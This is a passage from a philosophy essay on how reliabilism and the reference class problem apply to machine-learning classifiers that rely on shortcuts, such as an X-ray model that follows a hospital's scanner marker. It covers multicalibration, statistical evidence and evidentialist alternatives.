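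The scanner policy at hospital A doesn't meet that condition, because the same X-ray could come from hospital A or hospital C and the classifier would process it identically. If we can't divide the type by hospital, doctors at all three hospitals have the same success rate, which is 50% when the hospitals send equal numbers of images. Dividing by the marker, which is part of the input, leaves the rate at 50%. The repair avoids the collapse in this case, but the doctor at hospital A now gets the same verdict as the doctor at hospital C.

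A defender could narrow the problem from "diagnosing patients" to "diagnosing hospital A's patients", which would make the hospital admissible after all. Dutant and Olsson had already objected that Beebe assumes each process solves just one problem. When Smith looks at the maple, she is identifying the species of a tree, identifying the species of that particular tree, and finding out whether there are maples nearby.

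Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that the repaired rule has problems as serious as the original's. The rule makes process types far too narrow on one interpretation, and on the other it fails to clarify which beliefs are justified under reliabilism.

The adding example shows how easily types can become too narrow. If inputs define problems, multiplying 2 by 2 is a narrower problem than multiplying any two numbers, and people who solve it by adding are always right. Kampa suggests that we could distinguish inputs only as finely as the thinker's own concepts do, but anyone who can add can tell 2 and 2 from 2 and 3. A defender could instead say that multiplying 2 by 2 is too small to be a problem of its own. But then the rule doesn't determine whether the person's belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is justified until we know how large a problem has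 to be.

### Can deep networks find the class themselves?

Statisticians face a similar choice when they make a prediction about one person. In Salmon's example, William Smith wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. He belongs to two groups with very different survival rates, 40-year-old American men and heavy smokers. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, draws three criteria for a good reference class from earlier philosophers. The class should be narrow, contain enough data for reliable statistics, and be defined only by factors that matter to the prediction.

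The first two criteria conflict. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a person's health and habits have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so even records of a million people would average fewer than one person per combination. A statistician who uses fewer questions risks leaving out something important, but if she uses them all, she risks overfitting, which means her model matches accidents of the data that won't recur.

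Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can avoid this trade-off in some settings. An image has a separate feature for each pixel, which makes the class very narrow, but modern collections contain a huge number of images. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new examples, contrary to what statistics textbooks led people to expect. One possible explanation is the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. This method tends to arrive at simple solutions that give many features little or no weight. Buchholz concludes that such networks keep all the features that matter for prediction and drop the others, so they find a suitable class without anyone choosing it.

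But training would keep the marker at hospital A. Following it gets 95% of the labels right and is simpler than learning faint signs of disease in the lungs. By these criteria the marker is an excellent feature, because it does matter to predictions about hospital A's patients. Buchholz assumes that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same distribution. He also restricts his conclusion to networks that work reliably, since slight changes to the input can cause errors in some of them. A reliabilist therefore can't use his argument to find out where a network is reliable. The network may determine which patients to treat as similar when predicting disease, but we still have to choose which patients to judge it on.

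Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025) rejects even the limited claim. It points out that equally accurate networks often disagree about the same people, which is strong evidence that the networks haven't solved the problem. The objection isn't decisive, because Buchholz promises only a well-justified class, not a provably correct one. Still, if one network gives William Smith a 30% chance of surviving and an equally accurate one gives him 70%, he is no better off than he was with two survival tables.

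### Reconciling two models

Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data can settle the right class for a single person. They argue that the difficulty shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. The models they discuss output probabilities. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of disease that a model assigns to patient *x*. The model is consistent with a group *S*, within a margin *e*, if

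|average of *f*(*x*) over *S* − share of *S* with the disease| ≤ *e*.

Computer scientists call a model multicalibrated if its predicted probabilities approximately match the actual frequencies within every group on a chosen list. Developers don't have to decide whether a patient's age, sex or smoking matters most, because they can list all three, along with every overlap between them. The data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although rare groups require more.

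Salmon's standard requires that no possible division of a class make a difference. Roth and Tolbert observe that nobody could verify this with finite data. Multicalibration concerns only groups that people can identify and sample, so it doesn't collapse as Beebe's rule does. Developers can't include the group "patients about whom the model is wrong" unless they already know who is ill.

Two models can be consistent with every listed group and still disagree about many patients. Roth and Tolbert use a procedure, which they published with Scott Weinstein in 2023, to turn the disagreement into a new group:

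1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than *e*. Stop if they make up less than a share *e* of all patients.
2. Separate the patients for whom the first model's prediction is higher from those for whom the second model's is higher, and take the larger group. It contains at least a share *e*/2 of all patients.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for this group with the share who have the disease. The two averages differ by more than *e*, so at least one must be wrong by more than *e*/2.
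4. Correct that model's predictions for the group and go back to the first step.

Suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 patients. The first gives each of them a 30% chance of disease, the second gives each 70%, and 60 of the 100 turn out to be ill. The first model's predictions are 30 points too low on average, and raising them by that amount reduces its squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.009. If a gap of more than 5 points counts as disagreement, the models still disagree, so the next round lowers the second model's predictions from 70% to 60%. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

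With high probability, the procedure leaves neither model with a larger squared error than it had at the start, and the two models then differ by more than *e* for at most a fraction *e* of patients. In an example Roth and Tolbert give, with a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and models that are fairly accurate to begin with, the procedure would need on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patients, regardless of how many features the models use. A hospital with two conflicting models therefore doesn't have to pick one arbitrarily.

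The models may still disagree about 5% of patients, which is 500 people out of 10,000. They can also agree without being informative. If half of a hospital's patients are ill, two models that give every patient a 50% chance of being ill agree completely and match the overall rate.

### When the shortcut holds in every group

Suppose all the data come from hospital A. In every group on the list, half the patients are ill and the marker matches the disease 95% of the time. A model that assigns a 95% probability of illness to patients with the marker and 5% to those without it fits every group, so checking the groups doesn't reveal the shortcut.

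Reconciling this model with a better one can even introduce the shortcut into the better model. A second model might base its predictions on cloudy patches in the lungs. At every hospital, these appear in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of the marker. The lung model assigns an 80% probability of disease to patients with patches and 20% to those without.

At hospital A, about 83% of patients who have the marker but no patches are ill. The marker model gives them a 95% chance of being ill, and the lung model gives them 20%. If the procedure corrects both models until they match the actual rate, both will give such patients about 83%. At hospital C, however, only about 1% of such patients are ill. The lung model's original 20% is too high there, but much closer than 83%. The corrections made the lung model more accurate at hospital A by making it depend on the marker.

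Data from other hospitals can expose the shortcut, but only if the list contains the right groups. At hospital C, half the patients are ill and half have the marker, so the marker model's average prediction is 50%. The model is therefore consistent with the group "patients at hospital C", even though it gives nearly all the ill patients a low probability and nearly all the healthy ones a high probability. It fails on the narrower group of hospital C's patients with the marker, who get a prediction of 95% although only 5% of them are ill. Multicalibration allows groups defined by a model's own predictions, so developers can include this group if someone recorded which hospital each image came from.

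The corrected model depends on whether the records include the hospital, even when the images and patients are the same. If nobody recorded the hospital and all three hospitals contributed equally, half of all patients with the marker are ill, and so are half of those without it. Correcting the marker model for these two groups would make it give every patient a 50% probability of illness. If the records include the hospital, a corrected model can give patients with the marker a probability of 95% at hospital A, 50% at hospital B and 5% at hospital C. The marker would then be as useful at hospital C as at hospital A, but it would indicate health instead of illness.

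The guarantee for the reconciliation procedure covers only further patients from the distribution the data came from, not patients at a fourth hospital, or at hospital A after the manager changes the scanner policy on 1 July. Two models that both learned to follow the marker in June could agree about every patient in July, yet the beliefs doctors base on them would be right only half the time. To detect this in advance, developers would need images taken under other scanner policies, and they would have to decide which policies to include before running the procedure.

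## Do Clever Hans cases only expose an unspecified reference class?

If someone has to decide which scanner policies count before anyone can measure the marker classifier's reliability, perhaps that missing decision is all that goes wrong in a Clever Hans case. The argument for this view is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that different authors have defended separately:

1. A classifier is reliable or unreliable only relative to a class of inputs.
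2. In every Clever Hans case, the classifier is accurate on one class of inputs and inaccurate on another.
3. Once we state the class, the success rate there settles how well the classifier's outputs justify beliefs, and nothing about their justifying power is left to explain.
4. So Clever Hans cases show that nobody specified the class. They don't refute reliabilism.

The first premise follows from Grote and colleagues' definition of accuracy as relative to a distribution. The second seems true by definition, because *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* defines shortcuts as failing to transfer to harder tests.

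The nearest published claim to the third premise is Durán's (2025) view that an algorithm's output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. The premise adds that nothing else matters. Conee and Feldman state process reliabilism in this stronger form, using "if and only if". *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote 2023) describes a related line of thought in medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs that work in trials even when nobody understands how they work, so consistency seems to require the same attitude to programs.

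The argument works well for the original horse. On this view, his admirers wrongly assumed that his success with cards the questioner had seen extended to all cards. A visitor who distinguished the two kinds of card could even have used the horse to learn the number on a card the visitor couldn't see, by counting his taps, as long as the questioner could see it.

### Shortcuts that never fail in use

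A classifier can use a shortcut without performing any worse. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows this with inputs that have just two features, one related to the correct label in the same way everywhere and the other a shortcut. In one example, the stable feature matches the label 77.5% of the time, and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in training. Li proves that a standard training method then produces a classifier that simply follows the shortcut.

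Whether this does harm depends on the next group of data. If the shortcut matches the label 85% of the time there, the classifier is 7.5 percentage points more accurate than one that follows the stable feature, but if it matches only 35% of the time, the classifier does worse than a coin toss. The training and the learned rule are the same in both cases.

Features that don't cause the label can also help in new settings. *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports recent experiments in which models coped better with changed data when they used all the available variables, not only the causal ones. The paper's explanation is that unrecorded factors affect the data, and non-causal variables can carry information about them. Grote and colleagues observe that, outside the textbook examples, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust.

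A classifier can even use an irrelevant feature and never make a mistake. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh imagines a program that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is also 0 or 1. The program calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. When *x* and *y* are both 1, *y* adds 0.3 to *z*. But *y* never changes the answer, because *z* is 0 whenever *x* is 0 and at least 1 whenever *x* is 1.

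An unexpected cue can also be a good one. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) contrasts the Clever Hans problem with an "Actually Smart Hans Problem", where a network succeeds by using features that carry over to new data but that no human recognises. One of his examples of a successful network is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 contest, its predictions matched the experimentally measured shapes, to within experimental accuracy, in two thirds of the test cases, but it is very hard to work out what such a network has learned.

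The claim that a Clever Hans classifier is inaccurate on another class is therefore ambiguous. If it means that people actually give the classifier inputs on which it fails, the claim is false when the shortcut always works where people use it. If it means only that such inputs are conceivable, the claim is true, but equally true of human eyesight, which would fail in Alston's laboratory full of holograms. A defender can restrict the argument to shortcuts that fail somewhere people care about. The argument then covers the marker classifier at hospital C, but not a classifier whose shortcut always works for its users. If people still object to that classifier, a change of class can't be the reason.

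### A marker that always works

Suppose hospital A never changes its scanner policy and nobody uses the marker classifier anywhere else. The classifier's success rate is 95% on the test images, in the deployment population and in every past and future month. Suppose the hospital also has a lung program, which bases its outputs on the lungs and is right about 95% of the same patients. If justification depends only on the success rate, beliefs based on the two programs are equally well justified.

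Many people would still say something is wrong with the marker classifier. Two patients with identical lungs can get different labels because a porter took them to different rooms. The classifier, like the numerologist who identified elms by counting notches, has an excellent record, but its method seems to have little to do with the subject.

Part of the trouble is that the classifier's output merely repeats the staff's opinion, because staff at hospital A send the patients who seem sickest to the scanner with the marker. A doctor who knows that opinion and treats the output as a second one would overestimate the probability of disease. Half the patients have the disease, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The staff's choice of the marked scanner raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the output were independent evidence of the same strength, it would raise the odds to 361 to 1, or 99.7%,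 but it adds nothing, so the probability is still 95%. The 99.7% figure would be correct if the doctor used the lung program instead and its mistakes were unrelated to the staff's.

Reliabilists can explain this fault. Being 99.7% sure that a patient is diseased is different from simply believing it, and the extra confidence comes from a way of combining evidence that goes wrong here. The doctor may also believe that the program has found signs of disease in the lungs, and that belief is false every time. Neither mistake shows that the plain belief "this patient is diseased" lacks justification. A doctor who knows nothing about the scanners and just believes the output is a harder case for reliabilists.

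### Knowledge and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh discusses a similar case, in which a COVID-19 detector is accurate in practice but relies partly on the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. He accepts that beliefs based on the detector may be justified, because it is reliable, but he doubts that they amount to knowledge. Philosophers have distinguished knowledge from justified true belief since Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963. In a standard example, someone reads 8:14 from a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14. The belief is true and justified, but the person doesn't know the time.

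The clock-reader has a good method but happens to consult a faulty clock, whereas luck is part of the detector's method. Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer parallel in beliefs that rest on statistics alone. In the Blue Bus case, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Someone who always blamed the biggest company on such evidence would usually be right, but wouldn't know that a Blue Bus had caused this crash.

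Vandenburgh gives two reasons for the comparison. When a disease is rare, a program can be highly accurate just by hardly ever reporting it, like the one that always output "no pneumonia". Training also usually rewards accuracy regardless of how a program achieves it. He thinks this matters because we need knowledge before we can stop inquiring and act.

Vandenburgh explains what is missing with a condition called safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. A classifier that tells gulls from warblers by looking for water could be very reliable. But if we replace the gull in a picture with a warbler and keep the water, the classifier still outputs "gull", so he counts its original answer as unsafe.

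The Blue Bus comparison fits a program that rarely reports a disease, but it fits the marker classifier less well, as two well-known accounts of bare statistics show. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires 5. A single pellet kills the victim, and the probability that it was Tice's is 95%. In a survey that Thomson cites, over two thirds of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 95% or less. Yet she expects readers to be uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder.

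Thomson suspects that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the cab in an accident looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. The proportion of red cabs in town has no such connection to the accident. But the marker at hospital A is causally connected to the disease. The disease makes patients visibly ill, the staff notice and choose a scanner, the scanner prints the marker, and the classifier responds to it. By this test, the classifier's output is more like the witness's report than like the count of pellets.

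Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, draw a similar distinction in a different way. They compare testimony from a witness who is right about 70% of buses with evidence that a company owns 70% of them. Courts accept the testimony and typically reject the market-share evidence. Enoch and colleagues set the reference class problem aside because it affects both kinds of evidence equally. An unstated reference class therefore doesn't seem to explain why people distrust the market-share evidence.

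They explain it by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who concludes from million-to-one odds that her lottery ticket has lost would have believed this even if it had won. Someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper would not have believed it if the ticket had won, even if the overall chance of error is also one in a million. At hospital A, a healthy patient has a 95% chance of going to the scanner without the marker. If a diseased patient had been healthy, the classifier would therefore most probably have output "healthy", so the doctor's belief that the patient is diseased is sensitive.

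A small change to the story makes the marker much more like the Blue Bus. Suppose the hospital has two buildings, each serving a different town, and sees equal numbers of patients from each town. The disease affects 95% of patients from the first town and 5% from the second, and only the first building's scanner prints the marker. The classifier is still right 95% of the time for each output. But now the marker indicates only where patients live, and a healthy patient from the first town would be labelled "diseased" too. If knowledge requires sensitivity, the doctor at the original hospital can have it while a doctor here can't. An unspecified class doesn't explain this difference, since we have stated the class in both cases and the success rates are equal.

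Vandenburgh could reply that even in the original story we should imagine a healthy patient with the marker still in the image, just as he keeps the water behind the warbler, and that the output would then be false. But he concedes that animals and their backgrounds aren't really independent, and that their connection is hard to model. At hospital A, removing the disease while keeping the marker means imagining an exception to the hospital's routine. Deciding whether that exception is close enough to matter is much like deciding whether other scanner policies belong in the range of evaluation.

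He also suggests that the nearby situations may be those whose probability exceeds some threshold. A detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 could then provide knowledge where SARS is rare but not where it is common. At hospital A, 5% of patients with the marker are healthy, so a threshold of 1% would rule out knowledge and a threshold of 10% would allow it. But if 5% of the lung program's "diseased" outputs are also wrong, any threshold gives the same result for both. This version of safety can't explain why the marker classifier seems worse.

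### Could the fault lie outside justification?

Reliabilists can welcome Vandenburgh's distinction, because the third premise is about justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists regard justification as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. A belief based on the stable marker could therefore be justified without being knowledge.

Gettier distinguished justified true belief from knowledge long before anyone worried about shortcuts, so this reply wasn't invented to protect reliabilism from them. Applying it to the marker classifier is more questionable, because the tests for knowledge give different results in that case. If we choose a version of safety because it implies that the classifier lacks knowledge, we can't then use it to explain why the classifier lacks knowledge.

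We may also doubt that falling short of knowledge matters as much as Vandenburgh thinks. Enoch and colleagues deny that the law should care about sensitivity for its own sake, and they defend the law's caution about statistical evidence by appealing to incentives instead. A patient at hospital A might have to choose between the marker classifier and a lung program that is right only 90% of the time. If the scanner policy never changes, the patient has good reason to choose the marker classifier.

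Other philosophers think that bare statistics don't justify belief at all. Ross's list of explanations includes the view, which Buchak discusses, that statistics don't rationally support outright belief, and Smith's view that they don't provide "normic" justification. Evidence gives a belief normic justification only if some special explanation would be needed if the belief were false. A wrong guess about which company a bus belongs to needs no such explanation, since other companies' buses are on the road every day. If either view is right, the doctor in the two-town hospital is unjustified despite her 95% success rate, and the third premise is false. Reliabilists have to argue against these views, because repeating that only success rates count would assume the point at issue.

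Some of the unease may be moral. Vandenburgh remarks that people can reasonably object when an algorithm uses the wrong features to make decisions about them. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, which argues that people in general implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, discusses both moral and epistemic justification. We can test the moral explanation with a case that doesn't involve patients. Nobody is wronged when a program identifies gulls by the water behind them, so if beliefs based on that program still seem defective, morality can't be the whole explanation.

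### A class we care about without saying so

Another reliabilist reply is that people who object to the stable marker are thinking of a wider class than hospital A's patients. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a network trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. Classifying by shape and classifying by location are both valid solutions to the training task. People expect the network to use shape because they have a strong intuition to do so themselves.

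Perhaps people who hear about the marker classifier similarly think of hospitals in general, even when the story mentions only one. The classifier's outputs would then justify beliefs relative to hospital A but not relative to hospitals in general, as the argument from an unspecified class predicts.

A researcher could look for evidence for this reply that doesn't come from the verdict itself. Before mentioning the marker, the researcher could ask doctors where they would expect a program that "detects disease in chest X-rays" to work. If they answered "in most hospitals", they would already have had the wider class in mind. The researcher could then tell all of them about the marker, but only half of them about hospital A's permanent policy. If the reply is right, the doctors who know about the policy should object much less.

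If both groups objected equally, a reliabilist could still insist that the doctors cared about other hospitals without realising it. But the only evidence of that concern would be the objection it was meant to explain. The reliabilist would be calling the reference class "suitable" only because it fits an objection the doctors had already made.

Even if people have the wider class in mind, it may not be the one that determines justification. Suppose a blue wristband at one hospital means the patient is allergic to penicillin. A nurse there who sees a blue wristband justifiably believes that the patient has the allergy, although the colour may mean something else at another hospital. If justification required success across hospitals, her belief would be unjustified. The wristband is as local a cue as the marker, but the nurse knows what it means.

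### Finding out about the marker

Suppose a colleague tells the doctor at hospital A that the program relies on a marker in the corner of the image. It would be unreasonable for her to keep believing its outputs as before, even though she would still be right 95% of the time. A reliabilist can say that the news defeats her justification because it is evidence that the program fails at some hospitals, and for all she knows, hers is one of them.

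Reliabilists need an account of defeat whether or not classifiers learn shortcuts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her, perhaps wrongly, that the vase is white and lit by red lamps. Her belief seems to lose its justification, although she formed it by a reliable process.

Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is defeated if the person has another reliable process available and would have given up the belief if they had used it. Alice could have believed her friend, and the doctor could have reasoned from her colleague's warning. But Beddor has argued that the proposal has counterexamples, and both Lyons and Beddor have pointed out that it has difficulty with cases where the defeater is itself defeated.

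For example, a minute after the warning about the marker classifier, the doctor might learn that the staff send the sickest patients to the scanner with the marker and will always do so. She would then have good reason to believe the outputs again. But she would have given up the belief if she had reasoned from the warning alone. If reasoning of that kind is generally reliable, her belief is still defeated under Goldman's condition.

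Another proposal is that ignoring a warning changes the process type. After her friend speaks, Alice's process becomes using her eyes while disregarding testimony that they are misleading her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this proposal makes defeat depend on how we solve the generality problem.

With the stable marker, the change of type isn't enough to make the process unreliable. A doctor at hospital A who believes the program despite the warning is right 95% of the time, as is a doctor who never heard it. The warned doctor's process is unreliable only if we also count other people who ignore such warnings, including doctors at hospitals like B and C. We would then be judging her over many hospitals and her uninformed colleague over one. A reliabilist needs a reason for this difference other than the verdict that the warning defeats the warned doctor's belief.

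Defeat affects only doctors who find out about the marker, and the doctor in the original story never does. Readers do know about it, and they may judge her as if she knew too. That would explain their unease even if nothing is wrong with her belief. If this explanation is right, the unease should fade once readers keep in mind that hospital A's policy is permanent.

### What the doctor has reason to believe

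The classifier's success rate at hospital A depends on the classifier and the hospital. What the doctor knows doesn't affect that rate, though it does affect her reasons for expecting it. Schmidt and Blatt call reliabilist justification external. Internal justification requires the person to have reasons for thinking the process is reliable.

| What the doctor at hospital A knows | Success rate there | Her reason to expect it |
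|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the program or its record | 95% | None |
| The program follows a marker, but not who gets the marker | 95% | Little |
| The program follows a marker, and the policy is permanent | 95% | Strong |
| The program was right about 950 of 1,000 local patients, but not how it works | 95% | Strong, as long as the hospital's practice continues |

A doctor who knows nothing resembles Norman, a character the philosopher Laurence BonJour introduced in 1980 to challenge reliabilism. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it.

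If the uninformed doctor's belief seems unjustified for the same reason, the shortcut doesn't explain why. If she also knew nothing about the lung program, she would have no more reason to trust it. Norman's case may be a serious problem for reliabilism, but it is a different problem from the one about shortcuts.

When the doctor understands both the marker and the policy, she is in much the same position as the nurse with the wristbands. She can treat the marker as a sign of what the staff thought about the patient, and she knows what would make it stop working, so the shortcut doesn't undermine her belief. She could also check the corner of the image for the marker herself, without the program.

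The case of the doctor with 1,000 local results is the best test of whether success rates alone determine justification. She has good evidence about the relevant patients and has never heard of the marker. Suppose her colleague has an equally good local record for the lung program. Their beliefs have the same success rate, and their records give them equally strong reasons to expect it to continue. Anyone who thinks that only the colleague's beliefs are justified has to appeal to something else, perhaps how the disease explains the output. Explanationist theories of justification treat this kind of explanation as central.

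## Do other theories of justification avoid the problem?

Anyone who prefers the lung program for reasons other than its success rate needs a different theory of justification. Many philosophers treat the generality problem as a reason to give up reliabilism. Conee and Feldman, for instance, favour evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Some reliabilists answer that rival theories face the same problem, so it can't count against reliabilism in particular, which epistemologists call a parrying response.

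### Basing a belief on evidence

Suppose a man has excellent evidence that his neighbour is a thief, but believes it only because he dislikes her. His belief fits his evidence, but it isn't justified, because the evidence isn't why he holds it. Evidentialists therefore also require that a justified belief be based on the evidence that supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Comesaña argues that any attempt to explain basing leads to the generality problem or something very like it. He uses this argument to defend using basing in his own rule for typing processes.

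A doctor notices that her patient looks pale, then reads a program's output, "diseased", on a screen. She might base her belief that the patient is diseased on the output alone, on the output and the program's record, or on the patient's pallor as well. An evidentialist has to know which of these she based it on before deciding whether the belief is justified.

Jonathan Matheson replies that basing doesn't rescue reliabilism. Under Comesaña's rule, any belief in a mathematical theorem has a perfect record. Matheson points out that the same is true of any belief in a settled fact, even if someone believes that Barack Obama was president in 2013 because of a horoscope. A reliabilist could also count possible situations in which someone else was president, but would then have to specify which ones. Matheson thinks this exchanges one problem for another just as bad. An evidentialist can simply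 say that a horoscope is poor evidence about who was president.

The parallel is also incomplete because which evidence a belief rests on is a fact about that belief alone. Once evidentialists have identified the evidence, they can ask how good it is, whereas reliabilists still have to decide which other beliefs to count when measuring reliability. The parallel holds only if judging the evidence also requires choosing a class of cases.

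### Relying on a method because of its record

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, argues that it sometimes does. His main example is a doctor, Sandra, who uses a very simple classifier to decide whether a heart attack patient, Sam, is at high risk of dying within 30 days:

1. If the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was not above 91, the risk is high.
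2. Otherwise, if the patient is not over 62.5 years old, the risk is low.
3. Otherwise, the risk is high if the patient has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, and low if not.

Sandra knows that this method is more reliable than doctors' judgment. She applies it and concludes that Sam is at low risk. Her belief seems justified because she knows that the method is reliable and that she used it. But the way she formed the belief also belongs to countless other types. Bishop argues that evidentialists, like reliabilists, have to explain why the reliability of this type matters, rather than that of another.

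His example of Paula shows why an explanation is needed. She spends an afternoon doing thousands of simple sums, and in the last five minutes forms some absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five o'clock are true. If she got 2,990 of 3,000 sums right and 1 of her 20 optimistic beliefs is true, her success rate for the afternoon is 99%, but her optimistic beliefs are still unjustified.

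Bishop considers several ways to distinguish Sandra's case from Paula's without solving the generality problem. The relevant type might be the method a person has decided to rely on, but Paula has also decided to rely on hers. Sandra's belief might have inductive support, because most beliefs formed in this way are true, but Paula can say the same of hers. Or the facts about Sam might justify Sandra's belief, with the method's record adding nothing. Bishop replies that Sandra may not have examined those facts systematically, because she was relying on the method to do that.

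A critic could also claim, as a basic principle, that using certain methods justifies belief. Bishop objects that nobody has stated this principle, and that reliabilists could use it too if someone did. He imagines another doctor, Andres, who naturally reasons in the same three steps without knowing it. The principle couldn't depend on Sandra's choice of method or her knowledge of its record, since Paula has both. So it should also pick out the relevant type for Andres.

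Conee replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that an evidentialist can account for Bishop's examples without facing a similar problem. One way is to consider everything Paula knows. She knows that she formed her belief between noon and five, but also that it came from five minutes of wishful thinking. The second fact is more specific, and she has every reason to think that such beliefs are usually false. Sandra has no comparable information about Sam. This is a good answer to the inductive version of Bishop's argument, which is based only on the one success rate that each woman cites.

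*A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (Tolly 2017) defends both Comesaña and Bishop against their critics. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that if reliabilists must provide a theory of relevant types, so must the defenders of almost every competing theory. It also criticizes four formulations of the objection to reliabilism. But even if Tolly is right, Paula's case shows that an evidentialist can sometimes use more specific evidence to choose between two success rates.

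### Geraldine's basketball shots

Goldman's own response is that the generality problem isn't peculiar to theories of knowledge and justification, and that people can correctly call a process reliable without specifying its type in any detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, in which Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. Her success depends on how she grips the ball, where she looks and what angle she chooses. Henry can't describe all this in detail, but he can reasonably conclude that she uses some fairly reliable process.

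The second lesson is plausible and applies to classifiers. A doctor who has checked 1,000 outputs can conclude that whatever the program does works well on her patients. But what Henry can reasonably conclude is different from what makes his conclusion true. Conee and Feldman ask which type determines justification, and someone can be right that a process is reliable without being able to answer that question.

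The example also leaves open the range of situations in which the method has to be reliable. Suppose Geraldine aims by lining up the ball with a stain on the gym wall. Henry is right that her method is reliable in this gym, but she would miss most of her shots in another one. Watching her take more shots at home won't help him decide whether to pick her for an away game.

### Probability and scientific method

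Evidentialists face a related difficulty if they use probability to measure how well evidence supports a belief. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) discusses the kind of problem that William Smith faced with his two survival tables. Philosophers usually regard it as a problem for frequentism, which identifies probability with how often something happens in a class of cases.

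Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations of probability:

- The classical interpretation, which divides the possible outcomes into equally likely ones.
- The logical interpretation, on which probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim.
- The propensity interpretation, on which it is a tendency of a physical set-up.
- The subjectivist interpretation, on which it is a person's degree of belief.

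Some versions seem to avoid the problem, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide what people believe and do. For example, a doctor can be 95% confident in an output without mentioning any class of patients. If a colleague is only 50% confident, a subjectivist who requires only consistency can't say which of them to follow. Similarly, an evidentialist who treats "fitting the evidence" as a basic relation, with no further account of it, avoids the reference class problem but can't tell a doctor how much confidence a test score supports.

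In *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, Newman (2009) finds the same difficulty in inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting the hypothesis that best explains the data. Some philosophers defend science by arguing that its success would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it relies on the method it is meant to support. The argument's defenders answer, as reliabilists, that a reliable method can justify a conclusion even if nobody has first shown the method to be reliable.

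Newman objects that this method isn't a single type. Scientists have preferred explanations because they were simple, described a causal mechanism, unified different phenomena or made surprising predictions, and the acceptance of Newton's mechanics could count as an instance of several of these types. The types also have different track records. A preference for unifying explanations favoured the theories of Newton and Darwin, but it also favoured the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Newman adds that the reliability of even one kind of explanation varies between sciences and periods, so someone who had chosen the type would still have to choose the sciences and periods over which to measure its reliability.

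He criticises a reliabilist defence of science, so someone who doesn't measure explanations by their success rates can ignore part of the argument. But anyone who thinks justification depends on the best explanation still needs to know what to do when the simplest explanation isn't the most unifying one.

### How much does a test score support?

Suppose a doctor's only evidence is that a program output "diseased" and that it was right about 95% of 10,000 test images. An evidentialist can reconstruct her reasoning as follows:

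1. The program was right about 95% of the test images.
2. This image is relevantly like them.
3. So the program is probably right about this one.

The second step requires a reference class. If the test images came from hospital A and the doctor works at hospital C, the score supports her belief only if the differences between the hospitals don't matter. The score alone can't establish that they don't, because Goodman's puzzle about emeralds applies here too.

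An evidentialist can say that how strongly the score supports the doctor's belief depends on what else she knows. The score supports it less if she knows that classifiers often fail at new hospitals. If she has no such information, an evidentialist might say that the score supports her belief strongly, even though 95% of the program's outputs at hospital C are false. Reliabilists who count only hospital C's patients would call the belief unjustified.

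More specific evidence settled the matter for Paula, but it doesn't always. Suppose a doctor at hospital A has an 85-year-old patient. The program was right for 950 of 1,000 patients there, but for only 60% of patients over 80 in a study of other hospitals. Nobody has calculated its success rate for hospital A's patients over 80. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were over 80, they could account for all 50 errors or none, so the rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

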